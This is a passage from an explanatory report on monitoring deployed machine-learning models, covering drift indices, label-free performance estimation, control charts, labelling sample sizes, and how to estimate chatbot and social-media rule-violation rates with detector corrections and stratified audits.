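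These cut-offs have weak support. Potgieter and colleagues call them arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to a defined size of shift or to sampling error. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use them without considering the rates of false and missed alarms. The cut-offs are also not tied to a loss of accuracy, which is what a model's operator cares about.

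They fail worst in small samples, such as bank portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI averages roughly (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of new cases. With ten bins and 50 cases, that average is 0.18, well into the range that calls for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, the PSI for such a sample exceeded 0.25 by chance 24% of the time. With 100 cases, it did so less than 1% of the time.

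Potgieter and colleagues also object that the index misses shifts in large samples. They simulated a shift with a true index of 0.10, using ten bins, and the measured index exceeded 0.25 in more than half of the samples of 50 cases but in almost none of the samples of 500. This objection seems less convincing, because the larger samples measured the true value more accurately. The question is whether 0.25 is the right cut-off for the model.

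Their alternative is to choose the largest tolerable change in any bin and test whether the data have moved beyond it. This is better than testing for any change at all. However, the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows, from about four percentage points per bin with 50 cases in five bins to 0.15 points with 10,000 cases in 20 bins. A large bank that followed the recommendation would again receive alarms about trivial changes, so it would do better to set its own fixed tolerance. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the hospital's patients it is 15 + 20 + 25 + 25, or 85%. A manager can understand this figure without knowing statistics, but like the PSI, it doesn't measure the model's errors.

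### Does drift track performance in practice?

In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) write that engineers rely on drift measures despite their "weak correlation with actual performance loss". They cite two earlier studies of how engineers monitor their systems, so the phrase probably summarizes engineers' experience rather than a measured correlation.

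In their own experiment, they took a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service and reduced the recorded activity of its users in two ways. In one version they included more users who really were less active. In the other they imitated a failed join, an error in combining database tables, by setting activity to zero for a random half of the users. The model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, changed by 0.12 on average in the first version and by 0.09 in the second. Making both changes together disturbed the data more but changed the score by only 0.06, presumably because the effects partly cancelled out.

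Kore and colleagues studied this more directly in medical imaging, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Ontario between 2016 and 2020. Their drift test, which used the images and the model's outputs, detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, while the model's AUROC hardly changed. They present this as a reason to monitor data as well as performance, but it is equally good evidence that data can drift without hurting a model's performance. However, the AUROC measured how well the model recognised 14 established findings, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, so it is weak evidence of whether the model could help with a patient who had the new disease.

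Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed shifts that they knew to be harmless. The chest X-ray classifiers they studied turn an image into 1,024 internal numbers, from which a last layer calculates the outputs. Some changes to these numbers have no effect on the outputs because the last layer's weights cancel them out, and the researchers made only changes of this kind. An MMD test on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, although the outputs were the same to more than a dozen decimal places. The same test raised no alarms when it was run on the outputs.

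They then altered images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. Tests on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and tests on the outputs did so in 52%. To see whether any signal could predict harm, they measured how much the Brier score worsened. Predictions from the average change in the model's probabilities were off by about 0.007, compared with 0.015 for always guessing the average harm. Signals from the internal numbers did no better than guessing the average. But when the researchers defined harm as a loss of AUROC, an internal signal predicted it best, and the average change in probabilities did worse than guessing the average.

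This is the clearest evidence so far that a drift alarm is not the same as a loss of performance, but the ranking of the signals is less certain. The Brier score is calculated from the model's probabilities, so some link between the two was inevitable. The distortions were artificial, and both classifiers fell short of the preset minimum AUROC of 0.75. When the researchers repeated the work with two better classifiers, harmless changes again set off alarms, but this time the internal signals did help to predict harm.

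Other imaging studies are more favourable to drift measures. *CheXstray* (2022) combined information about the scan, the image's appearance and the model's outputs into one score, and found that this score agreed with the model's performance in aggregate. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that performance varied more when its drift score was high, but did not always get worse. Performance occasionally improved for some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue. The study calls a high score a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of changes in performance. The CAN score fits this description too, since shifts in its inputs explained almost none of its decline.

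A drift alarm is probably evidence that the system's performance has changed, but it does not show how much, or even whether performance got worse. If the monitor raises no alarm, that is some evidence against covariate shift but very little against concept shift.

### What input tests are good for

Input tests are still worth running, mainly because they take little computing time and require no labeling. Each of the checks that Badea and colleagues timed took about six milliseconds or less after the model had processed a batch of 200 images. The result is available the same day.

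They are also good at catching broken data pipelines, the main suspected cause in Kopanitsa's hospital study. Suppose 10% of a streaming service's users normally have no recorded activity, and a failed join sets activity to zero for a random half of all users. The share of users with no recorded activity rises to 55%. With two bins, active and inactive, the PSI is about 1.08, more than four times the highest customary cut-off.

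Some pipeline faults are much harder to detect. If a hospital's software delivers yesterday's laboratory results instead of today's, the overall distribution of results will look normal even though many patients' values are wrong. Leest and colleagues note that a short delay in one input may do serious damage, while a failed join that empties a group of columns may hardly matter. Operators therefore also need to check directly how old the data are and how many values are missing.

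Input tests can even reveal a mistake in measuring performance. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks its model every month on a fixed mix of 90 men and 10 women. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The check then gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the share of women among the hospital's patients rises to 90%, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the check still gives 9.2%. Counting incoming patients by sex would reveal that the fixed mix no longer matches them.

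When an alarm goes off, the cause matters more than the size of the index. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and looks up everyone for marketing, which adds an enquiry to every record. Customers are no more likely to default than before, but the model now rates many of them as riskier. Excluding marketing enquiries would fix the problem rather than hide it, as retraining might eventually do.

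If the data are sound, the next step is to obtain some true outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having experts label the cases that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model on those. In their experiments, experts needed to label only 0.1% to 1% of the cases to get a good approximation of the model's accuracy on the new data. This works only when an expert can supply the answer immediately, as with a scan. For other cases, researchers have developed methods that estimate error without labels. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one that aims to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful.

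## Can a decline be detected before the true outcomes arrive?

A decline can often be detected before the true outcomes arrive, as long as the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Input tests measure only how far the data have shifted. Several other methods use cases whose outcomes are not yet known to estimate the error rate or look for signs that it has risen. Each of these methods relies on an assumption about the shift that only true outcomes can confirm, so a team that uses them still needs to label some cases.

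### Estimating error from confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its prediction. If the model is well calibrated, the simplest estimate of its accuracy is its average confidence over all new cases.

Suppose a hospital knows the outcomes of ten of last year's patients, and the model was wrong about two of them. The hospital doesn't yet know the outcomes of ten new patients.

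| | Confidence in each prediction (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's patients | 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 55 | 82% |
| New patients | 98, 94, 90, 84, 75, 70, 62, 60, 57, 52 | 74% |

Last year's average of 82% was close to the true accuracy of 80%. The average for the new patients is 74%, so the estimated error rate is 26%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed a different calculation, average thresholded confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The analyst finds a confidence threshold such that the share of old cases below it equals the old error rate. Here two of the ten old cases must fall below it, so a threshold of 65% works. The estimated error rate for new cases is the share below the same threshold, which is four out of ten, or 40%.

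Ten patients are far too few for either estimate, but the gap between 26% and 40% is a fair warning. In tests on standard image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues found that their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Average confidence is known to be less reliable for neural networks, because they tend to be overconfident. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that estimates from plain confidence consistently exceeded actual performance, so a monitor that used them would tend to miss a decline. However, in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that average confidence beat more complex methods in many simulations with two-class models, though the best method depended heavily on the case.

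Calibrated confidence can also give estimates of measures other than accuracy. Suppose the model predicted sepsis for four of the new patients, with confidence of 90%, 75%, 60% and 57%. Those add up to 2.82 expected true cases, so the estimated positive predictive value is 2.82 / 4, or about 71%. The model predicted no sepsis for the other six patients, and its confidences for them add up to 4.60, so the expected number of missed cases is 6 − 4.60, or 1.40. Estimated sensitivity is 2.82 / (2.82 + 1.40), or about 67%.

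The accuracy of these figures depends on the model's calibration, and a model calibrated on last year's patients may be poorly calibrated on new ones. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) recalibrate the model for the new mix of patients. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and use it to weight the old cases. If the two samples are the same size, an old case that the classifier gives a 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. They then fit a new calibration curve to the weighted old cases, whose outcomes they know, and apply it to the new ones. They prove that the error in estimated accuracy can't exceed the remaining calibration error, so if the recalibrated probabilities are off by three percentage points on average, estimated accuracy is off by at most three points.

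They tested this on US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states and five types of model. They trained the models on 2015 data and the estimators on 2016 data, then tested on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Across 959 combinations of data and model, their method beat the alternatives. Census answers probably change slowly over two years, though, so the result is weaker evidence about a sudden shock such as a pandemic.

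### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The fever rule from earlier sections shows the basic problem. Nurses treat every fever as an alert. At launch, 135 of every 1,000 patients had a fever, 50 had sepsis, and the rule was wrong for 10.5% of patients. Now 170 of every 1,000 have a fever. At least three explanations fit:

| What happened | Septic patients per 1,000 | Positive predictive value | Error rate |
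|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis became twice as common (label shift) | 100 | 47% | 11.0% |
| More patients of the feverish kind arrived, with the same risk as before (covariate shift) | 60 | 30% | 12.9% |
| A virus gave fever to 35 more patients without sepsis (concept shift) | 50 | 24% | 14.0% |

The hospital sees the same 170 fevers in all three cases, so a method that assumes covariate shift will estimate an error rate of 12.9% whichever explanation is true. More temperature data will not correct that estimate.

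Garg and colleagues prove that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data, even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, unless some assumption leaves only one possible relation between inputs and outcomes. So no single method works for every kind of shift, and they acknowledge that their own must fail on some.

Input tests cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. The model's predictions and confidence also stay the same, so estimates based on them miss the shift too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated such shifts in two domains and found that all of its warning measures changed by exactly zero. That result was logically certain, so it mainly confirms that the software worked. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) aims to detect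 only shifts that also alter the inputs.

Each method replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption. Average confidence requires the model's probabilities to stay calibrated on the new data. Thresholded confidence requires the share of cases below the old threshold to keep matching the error rate. The method of Białek and colleagues requires covariate shift, and also needs old cases that resemble the new ones, since it can only reweight patients in the old data. A hospital may have good reason to believe one of these assumptions, for instance because it has just taken over a rural practice and the disease itself is the same, but that reason has to come from outside the data.

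### Disagreement among models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar cases and tend to diverge on unfamiliar ones, and where two models give different answers, at least one must be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues use this as a warning sign in their method, D3M (disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring), which has three steps:

1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the deployed model's prediction. Each random draw from the range acts as an alternative model.
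2. Take a random batch of familiar cases that were not used in training, say 50, and calculate how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed model. Record the highest rate. Repeat this many times to learn what the highest rate normally looks like.
3. Do the same with 50 new cases. Raise an alarm if their highest rate falls in the top 10% of the recorded ones.

For example, if the highest rate was below 20% in nine out of ten familiar batches, a new batch with a highest rate of 26% would set off the alarm. After launch, the monitor works without true outcomes or the original training data, which helps where privacy rules limit how long a hospital can keep records.

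The method is less distinctive than it sounds, because much of the disagreement it measures is low confidence in another form. The alternatives differ only in the last layer and agreed with the deployed model too often, so the researchers drew each alternative's answer at random according to its probabilities. An alternative that gives a patient a 60% chance of sepsis will therefore answer "no sepsis" 40% of the time. This method could also miss a network that is confidently wrong about new patients.

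Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets on which models were known to get worse: heart-disease records from different hospitals, a new version of a standard set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1), and microscope slides of lymph nodes from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of test batches in which each method raised an alarm. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, has to retrain models during monitoring. The last column shows results for the old-versus-new classifier from the previous section.

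| | D3M, 10 cases | D3M, 20 cases | D3M, 50 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Old-versus-new classifier, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 98% |
| Photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Lymph nodes | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 59% |

D3M can detect a decline from only 50 unlabelled cases, and it was more consistent across the three collections than the old-versus-new classifier. However, its results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs for heart disease with 50 cases. A hospital would deploy only one trained copy and wouldn't know whether that copy was a good one.

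A method can also do well on these tests by reacting to any change, harmful or not. The evidence on false alarms comes from a model that used hospital records to predict whether general internal medicine patients would die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on data from before 2018 and applied it to each half-year afterwards. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures of other ages. Performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the decline, but so did all the methods they compared it with.

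The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for a given patient is the same before and after launch, which rules out concept shift. It describes an idealised version of D3M that searches every model that fits the training data well, whereas D3M itself samples a few. Even the idealised version can fail if the deployed model was mediocre to begin with. The models it searches may then disagree so much on familiar cases that extra disagreement on new ones doesn't stand out, and the alarm is hardly more likely to go off in a real decline than by chance.

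### A few true outcomes and many estimates

A small number of true outcomes removes the need for most of these assumptions. In the prediction-powered risk monitoring of Zhang and colleagues, a second model guesses the correct answer for every new case, and a person supplies the true answer for a few of them. The true answers serve to correct the guesses:

estimated risk = estimated loss on the unlabelled cases + (true loss − estimated loss) on the labelled cases

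Suppose the deployed model's error rate, judged by the second model's guesses, is 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases and 10% on 100 labelled cases. The true rate on the labelled cases is 15%, so the second model's figure is five percentage points too low, and the corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10), or 17%. This estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, because any consistent mistake in the 12% also appears in the 10% and cancels out. If the second model is good, the estimate is also less noisy than one based on the 100 labels alone. The full method multiplies the estimated losses by a weight, learned from past data, that reduces their influence when the second model is unreliable.

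Zhang and colleagues tested this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule, using one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. They accepted a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, much higher than the usual 5%.

| | True running risk crosses the threshold | Alarm with labels and estimates | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, with gradually noisier images | step 600 | about step 760 | about step 800 |
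| Small language model, with harder questions from step 200 | step 280 | about step 500 | about step 530 |

In the image test, a monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. Adding estimates to the labels shortened the delay modestly, by about a fifth for images and an eighth for questions. The quality of the second model mattered more. In the question-answering test, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the second model and at about step 509 with the weakest one. Even with GPT-4.1, the delay was 170 steps, which is more than five months for a company that has a person check one reply a day.

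This monitor can detect concept shift because it uses current outcomes, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same stream as the unlabelled ones. It is easy to break this condition without noticing. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, transfers to intensive care became known within days while specialist diagnoses took weeks, so the first outcomes to arrive would overrepresent the sickest patients. The method is better suited to tasks where an expert can label a random case on request, such as checking scans or chatbot replies, than to loans.

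*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) builds a similar alarm from estimated errors alone. Zhang and colleagues object that its limit on false alarms then depends on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate.

### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

If engineers know what has changed, they can make the same change to old data with known outcomes and measure how much the model's performance drops. Leest and colleagues developed a method for doing this, noting that existing methods assume one source of change. In their streaming-service example, a failed join had set activity to zero for half of the users. Reweighting old users to match the new data gave an F1 estimate that was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming that nothing had changed. It gave more weight to old users who really were inactive and likely to leave, while many of the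 new zeros belonged to active users.

The method treats pipeline faults and changes in the population separately. Suppose age is missing from 60% of recent records and the software fills the gaps with a standard value. The engineers delete age from a random 60% of the old records and fill the gaps in the same way. They then weight the old records so that inputs the fault didn't touch, such as country and activity, match the current population. They run the model on these records and score its predictions against the known outcomes. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they run the test again with that fault repaired.

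Leest and colleagues tried this on 12 benchmark datasets and on three cases that unfolded over time: subscribers leaving a music service, taxi trip durations and loan defaults. They introduced six kinds of fault, including missing fields, stale data and changed category codes. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

| | Assume no change | Reweight only | Reproduce faults and reweight |
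|---|---|---|---|
| 12 benchmark datasets | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Music subscribers | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The combined method usually did best, but assuming no change was slightly more accurate for the F1 score of the loan model with missing values.

A simulated twelve-week run of the music service shows what the method can do and where it fails. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive, and five faults developed during the run. In week 6, the join with the user profiles failed for many records, but the test showed that repairing it would hardly help, whereas correcting a payment code would. In week 9, the test correctly identified a currency mix-up as the fault most worth fixing. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity record would have lowered the F1 score.

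In week 8, however, the model's performance dropped sharply for reasons unrelated to the introduced faults, and the method missed the drop. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled since the week before, and the researchers don't know why. If users with the same records had become more likely to leave, reweighting old users could not have shown it. The experiments also assumed that the engineers had identified each fault correctly, although estimates improved even when they had found only some of the faults. The method is therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for detecting whether anything is wrong.

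### When a change justifies an alarm

Every monitor raises some false alarms by chance, and frequent testing produces more of them. If nothing has changed and a hospital runs an independent test of its model every week at the 5% level, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm within a year and should expect two or three. Tests that share data, such as weekly tests that each cover the last three months, are correlated, which lowers the chance of at least one false alarm but leaves it well above 5%.

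With the Bonferroni correction, the hospital would run each of the year's 52 tests at about the 0.1% level. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this is too cautious when tests overlap. The correction also requires the hospital to know in advance how many tests it will run.

Control charts are instead designed for a tolerable interval between false alarms. Suppose a team labels 100 random cases a week and the baseline error rate is 10%. The standard error of the weekly rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or three percentage points. A conventional chart has its limit three standard errors above the baseline, here at 19%, so 20 errors in a week trigger an alarm. The table compares this with a weekly test at roughly the 5% level, which 16 errors are enough to trigger.

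| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to an alarm if the error rate jumps to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or more errors in a week | 88% | 25 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 20 or more errors in a week | 10% | about 10 years | 9 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 10 | about 10% | about 10 years | about 5 weeks |

The third rule is a cumulative sum chart. Each week the team subtracts 12.5, the midpoint between 10 and 15, from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which never goes below zero. The total usually stays low at an error rate of 10% but grows by an average of 2.5 a week at 15%. Because the total adds up the excess errors from several slightly bad weeks, the chart detects a small lasting rise in about half the time the ordinary chart takes, with a similar number of false alarms. It seems the best simple choice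 for most teams with a steady flow of labels.

A control chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. The sequential tests of Podkopaev and Ramdas limit the chance of ever raising one, however often anyone checks the results. Tests with this guarantee take longer to detect a decline, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments show, especially after a long period of good performance. One remedy is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm as soon as any of them does. This makes the guarantee weaker and more like that of a control chart. If each test has a 1-in-500 chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 500 weeks.

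An alarm also depends on which periods the monitor compares. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that an alarm from a test for concept shift shows only that the chosen windows of data look different, since there is usually no independent record of when a concept changed. It also warns against judging such monitors by whether they improve the model's accuracy. Up to a point, monitors that raise more alarms tend to give higher accuracy, so an improvement doesn't prove that the alarms were right.

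The evidence required for an alarm therefore depends on the action it triggers. If an analyst will only label 50 more cases, a few false alarms a year do little harm, and an estimate from unlabelled data is enough. Switching off sepsis alerts or replacing the model should require true outcomes that credibly show the error rate has exceeded the tolerance.

### How many outcomes to label

Let p₀ be the baseline error rate and p₁ the higher rate that a team wants to detect. The number of random cases it must label each week is roughly

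n = (a × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here a is the alarm limit in standard errors, which is 1.645 for a single test at the 5% level and 3 for a control chart. The value of b sets the chance of catching the rise in the first week, and 0.84 gives a chance of 80%. With a baseline of 10%, the formula gives these weekly numbers:

| Error rate rises to | Single test at the 5% level | Control chart |
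|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,470 | 3,440 |
| 15% | 250 | 580 |
| 20% | 70 | 150 |

A team that wants to catch a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% within a week, without frequent false alarms, needs to label about 580 cases a week. If it can wait four weeks and test the pooled results once, about 145 a week is enough. Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many labels.

Sequential tests with a tolerance need more labels, because they must show that the error rate is above the tolerated level, not just above the baseline. An approximate formula from Zhang and colleagues gives the number of labels needed for the version that uses labels only. With a threshold of 15% and a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, that version needs about 2,300 labels if the true error rate is 17%, 460 if it is 20% and 150 if it is 25%. To get an alarm within four weeks, the team would need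 to label about 580, 115 or 38 cases a week, respectively. These figures are optimistic because they assume that monitoring starts when the error rate rises, that the threshold already allows for uncertainty in the baseline, and that the team has tuned the test to the size of the rise.

A second model that estimates errors can reduce the number of labels needed. Under Zhang and colleagues' variance formula, with 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one, the number falls from 580 to about 310 if the second model's error estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with the true errors. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls by only 8%. Sequential tests lose part of this reduction because the combined estimate can take a wider range of values, which widens its limits.

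The required sample is much larger when the error that matters affects only rare cases. Suppose a hospital wants to know within a week whether its sepsis model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. The control chart formula gives a sample of about 250 septic patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the hospital would have to establish the outcomes of about 5,000 patients every week. Most hospitals would have to collect results over months or settle for detecting only a much larger fall.

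## What does a rising rate of rule violations show?

For many systems, no true outcome ever arrives. Nothing that happens after a chatbot's reply proves it acceptable or unacceptable, so the operator writes rules, such as a ban on instructions for making weapons, and tracks the violation rate, the share of outputs or actions that break one. In practice the operator knows only the share that a detector flags, and a rise in that share can have at least five causes:

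- The system behaves worse.
- The mix of users or requests has changed.
- The rule has changed.
- The detector has changed.
- The operator is searching harder.

Worse behaviour and a riskier mix of users both cause more actual violations, so either can count as degradation. The other changes can raise the reported rate even if every reply stays the same.

A small change in the mix of requests can cause a large change in the overall violation rate. Suppose 99% of requests to a chatbot are ordinary, and 0.05% of the replies to them break a rule. The other 1% are attempts to get around the rules, and 5% of those succeed. The overall violation rate is about 0.1%. If such attempts grow to 2% of requests, the rate rises to about 0.15%, although the model handles each kind of request exactly as before. An operator who tracks the two kinds separately will see that neither rate has changed.

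### Violations per what?

An operator can count violations per reply, per conversation, per task or per view, and one of these rates can rise while another stays the same. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1% chance of containing a violation and one with 30 replies has about a 3% chance. The rate per conversation therefore roughly triples if conversations grow from ten replies to 30, even though the rate per reply hasn't changed. An AI agent that takes 200 actions to finish a task, with the same 0.1% chance each time, will break a rule in about 18% of its tasks.

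The best denominator depends on the harm. For an agent that could delete a customer's database, the rate per task is closer to what the customer cares about. Social media companies mostly count views, because a post that nobody sees does little damage. Meta's *Prevalence* defines its measure as the estimated share of content views on Facebook or Instagram that were of violating content.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

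A detector misses some violations and flags some harmless outputs. The observed rate is therefore

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that judge other models' outputs.

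In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100,000 replies, 0.1% of which actually break a rule, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Violations flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90 | 999 | 1.09% |
| True rate doubles to 0.2% | 180 | 998 | 1.18% |
| Specificity falls to 98.5%, true rate still 0.1% | 90 | 1,499 | 1.59% |

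There are 999 harmless replies for every violation, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A doubling of real violations therefore barely changes the share of replies flagged, while a drop of half a percentage point in specificity raises it enough to look like a surge in violations.

For the first row, the correction gives (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the correction depends on current figures for sensitivity and specificity. A team that did not notice the fall in specificity would put the old value of 99% into the formula and conclude that the true rate had risen to 0.66%.

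The correction also requires very precise estimates of the judge's error rates. If the team estimates a specificity of 99% from 1,000 harmless replies, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.8%. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 38,000 labelled replies. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to divide the labels between harmless replies and violations that keeps the interval as short as possible. When violations are rare, most of the labels should go to harmless replies.

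*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to little more than 1. If sensitivity is 30% and specificity is 75%, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the social media company Pinterest has used for over a year to estimate the daily share of views going to violating posts. The company normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false positive rate (1 − specificity) exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. For a measured rate of 0.1%, it would apply the correction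 if specificity were below 99.99%, a level that is very hard for any detector, human or machine, to reach.

### Random audits and stratified samples

Instead of correcting the detector's count, an operator can have people judge a random sample of outputs, flagged or not. The results of a random audit don't depend on how hard the operator searches or which users complain. But audits are expensive when violations are rare, because people have to label many replies. If 0.1% of all replies break a rule, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no violations. By the formula from the previous section, a single test needs about 8,000 labelled replies for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled to 0.2%.

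For the rarest violations, an audit can only give an upper limit. If reviewers find no violations in n random cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Meta publishes such limits for terrorist propaganda, giving 0.04% as an example, and warns that changes of a few hundredths of a percentage point may mean nothing.

Stratified sampling gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. The operator divides the outputs into groups by risk, samples the risky groups more heavily, and then weights each group's results by its true size. In the chatbot example, reviewers could check all 1,089 flagged replies and a random 2,911 of the 98,911 unflagged ones, for a total of 4,000. They would find all 90 flagged violations and count each violation found in the unflagged sample as 34 (98,911 / 2,911). The standard error of the estimate is about 0.018 percentage points, compared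 with 0.050 for a simple random sample of 4,000. About three times in four, the reviewers would find none of the ten unflagged violations and would estimate the rate at 0.09%, which is close enough for most purposes.

This design also protects the estimate against changes in the detector. If specificity fell to 98.5%, the reviewers would have 500 more flagged replies to check, but the estimate would still be right on average, because the detector only affects which replies they check. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the risk score that guides their sampling progressively worse. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value in relative terms, but its confidence interval widened by up to 63%.

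YouTube estimates the share of views that go to violating videos in a similar way. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) is a review of the method that Google requested and paid for. A classifier scores each video, YouTube divides views into four levels of risk plus a group without scores, and reviewers judge a sample from each. YouTube revises the sample sizes every day, using violation rates from the previous 90 days. Barnett, a statistician at MIT, simulated a day with 4,000 sampled views and a true violation rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk group had 80% of the views but about half of the sample. The standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for simple random sampling. This is a smaller gain than in the chatbot example, where the detector separates the two kinds of reply more sharply.

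Pinterest weights its samples by both views and risk score, which made violating posts six to eleven times as common in the sample as they were when it weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. Few operators could pay people to label that many posts. Pinterest uses a language model instead, and the model's errors can bias the estimate in a way that errors in the risk score can't.

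### Removals compared with views

Many companies publish the number of items they have removed, which is a poor guide to how many violations occur. In the spring of 2020, YouTube sent its reviewers home because of COVID-19 and let its software remove videos more freely. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it removed more than twice as many videos as in the quarter before. The share of appeals that led to reinstatement rose from 25% to 50%, which suggests that many of the extra removals were mistakes, although creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Yet the estimated share of views on violating videos hardly changed, from 0.17–0.20% to 0.18–0.21%, according to Google's *Views*.

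In early 2025, by contrast, Meta raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post and began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation, with small rises for bullying and violent content.

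The number of removals and the number of views also differ because views are spread unevenly across videos. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* lists 9.46 million videos removed in one quarter. About 90% of them had no more than 100 views each, for a total of at most 114 million views. The 1.3% with more than 10,000 views each had at least 1.2 billion in total. Missing a few popular videos therefore matters more to viewers than missing millions of obscure ones.

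Prevalence measures only the violations that enforcement failed to stop, so a flat figure could mean that violations stayed level or that violations and removals both rose. A chatbot company has the same problem if its filter blocks some replies before users see them. It should measure the violation rate both before and after the filter, because improvements to the filter can hide a rise in the model's violations.

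Counting views does not solve the problem of the detector either. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook over a year and a half of Meta's reports.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | In Q2, the efforts to reduce mistakes; in Q3, largely changes to reviewers' training and workflow |
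| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

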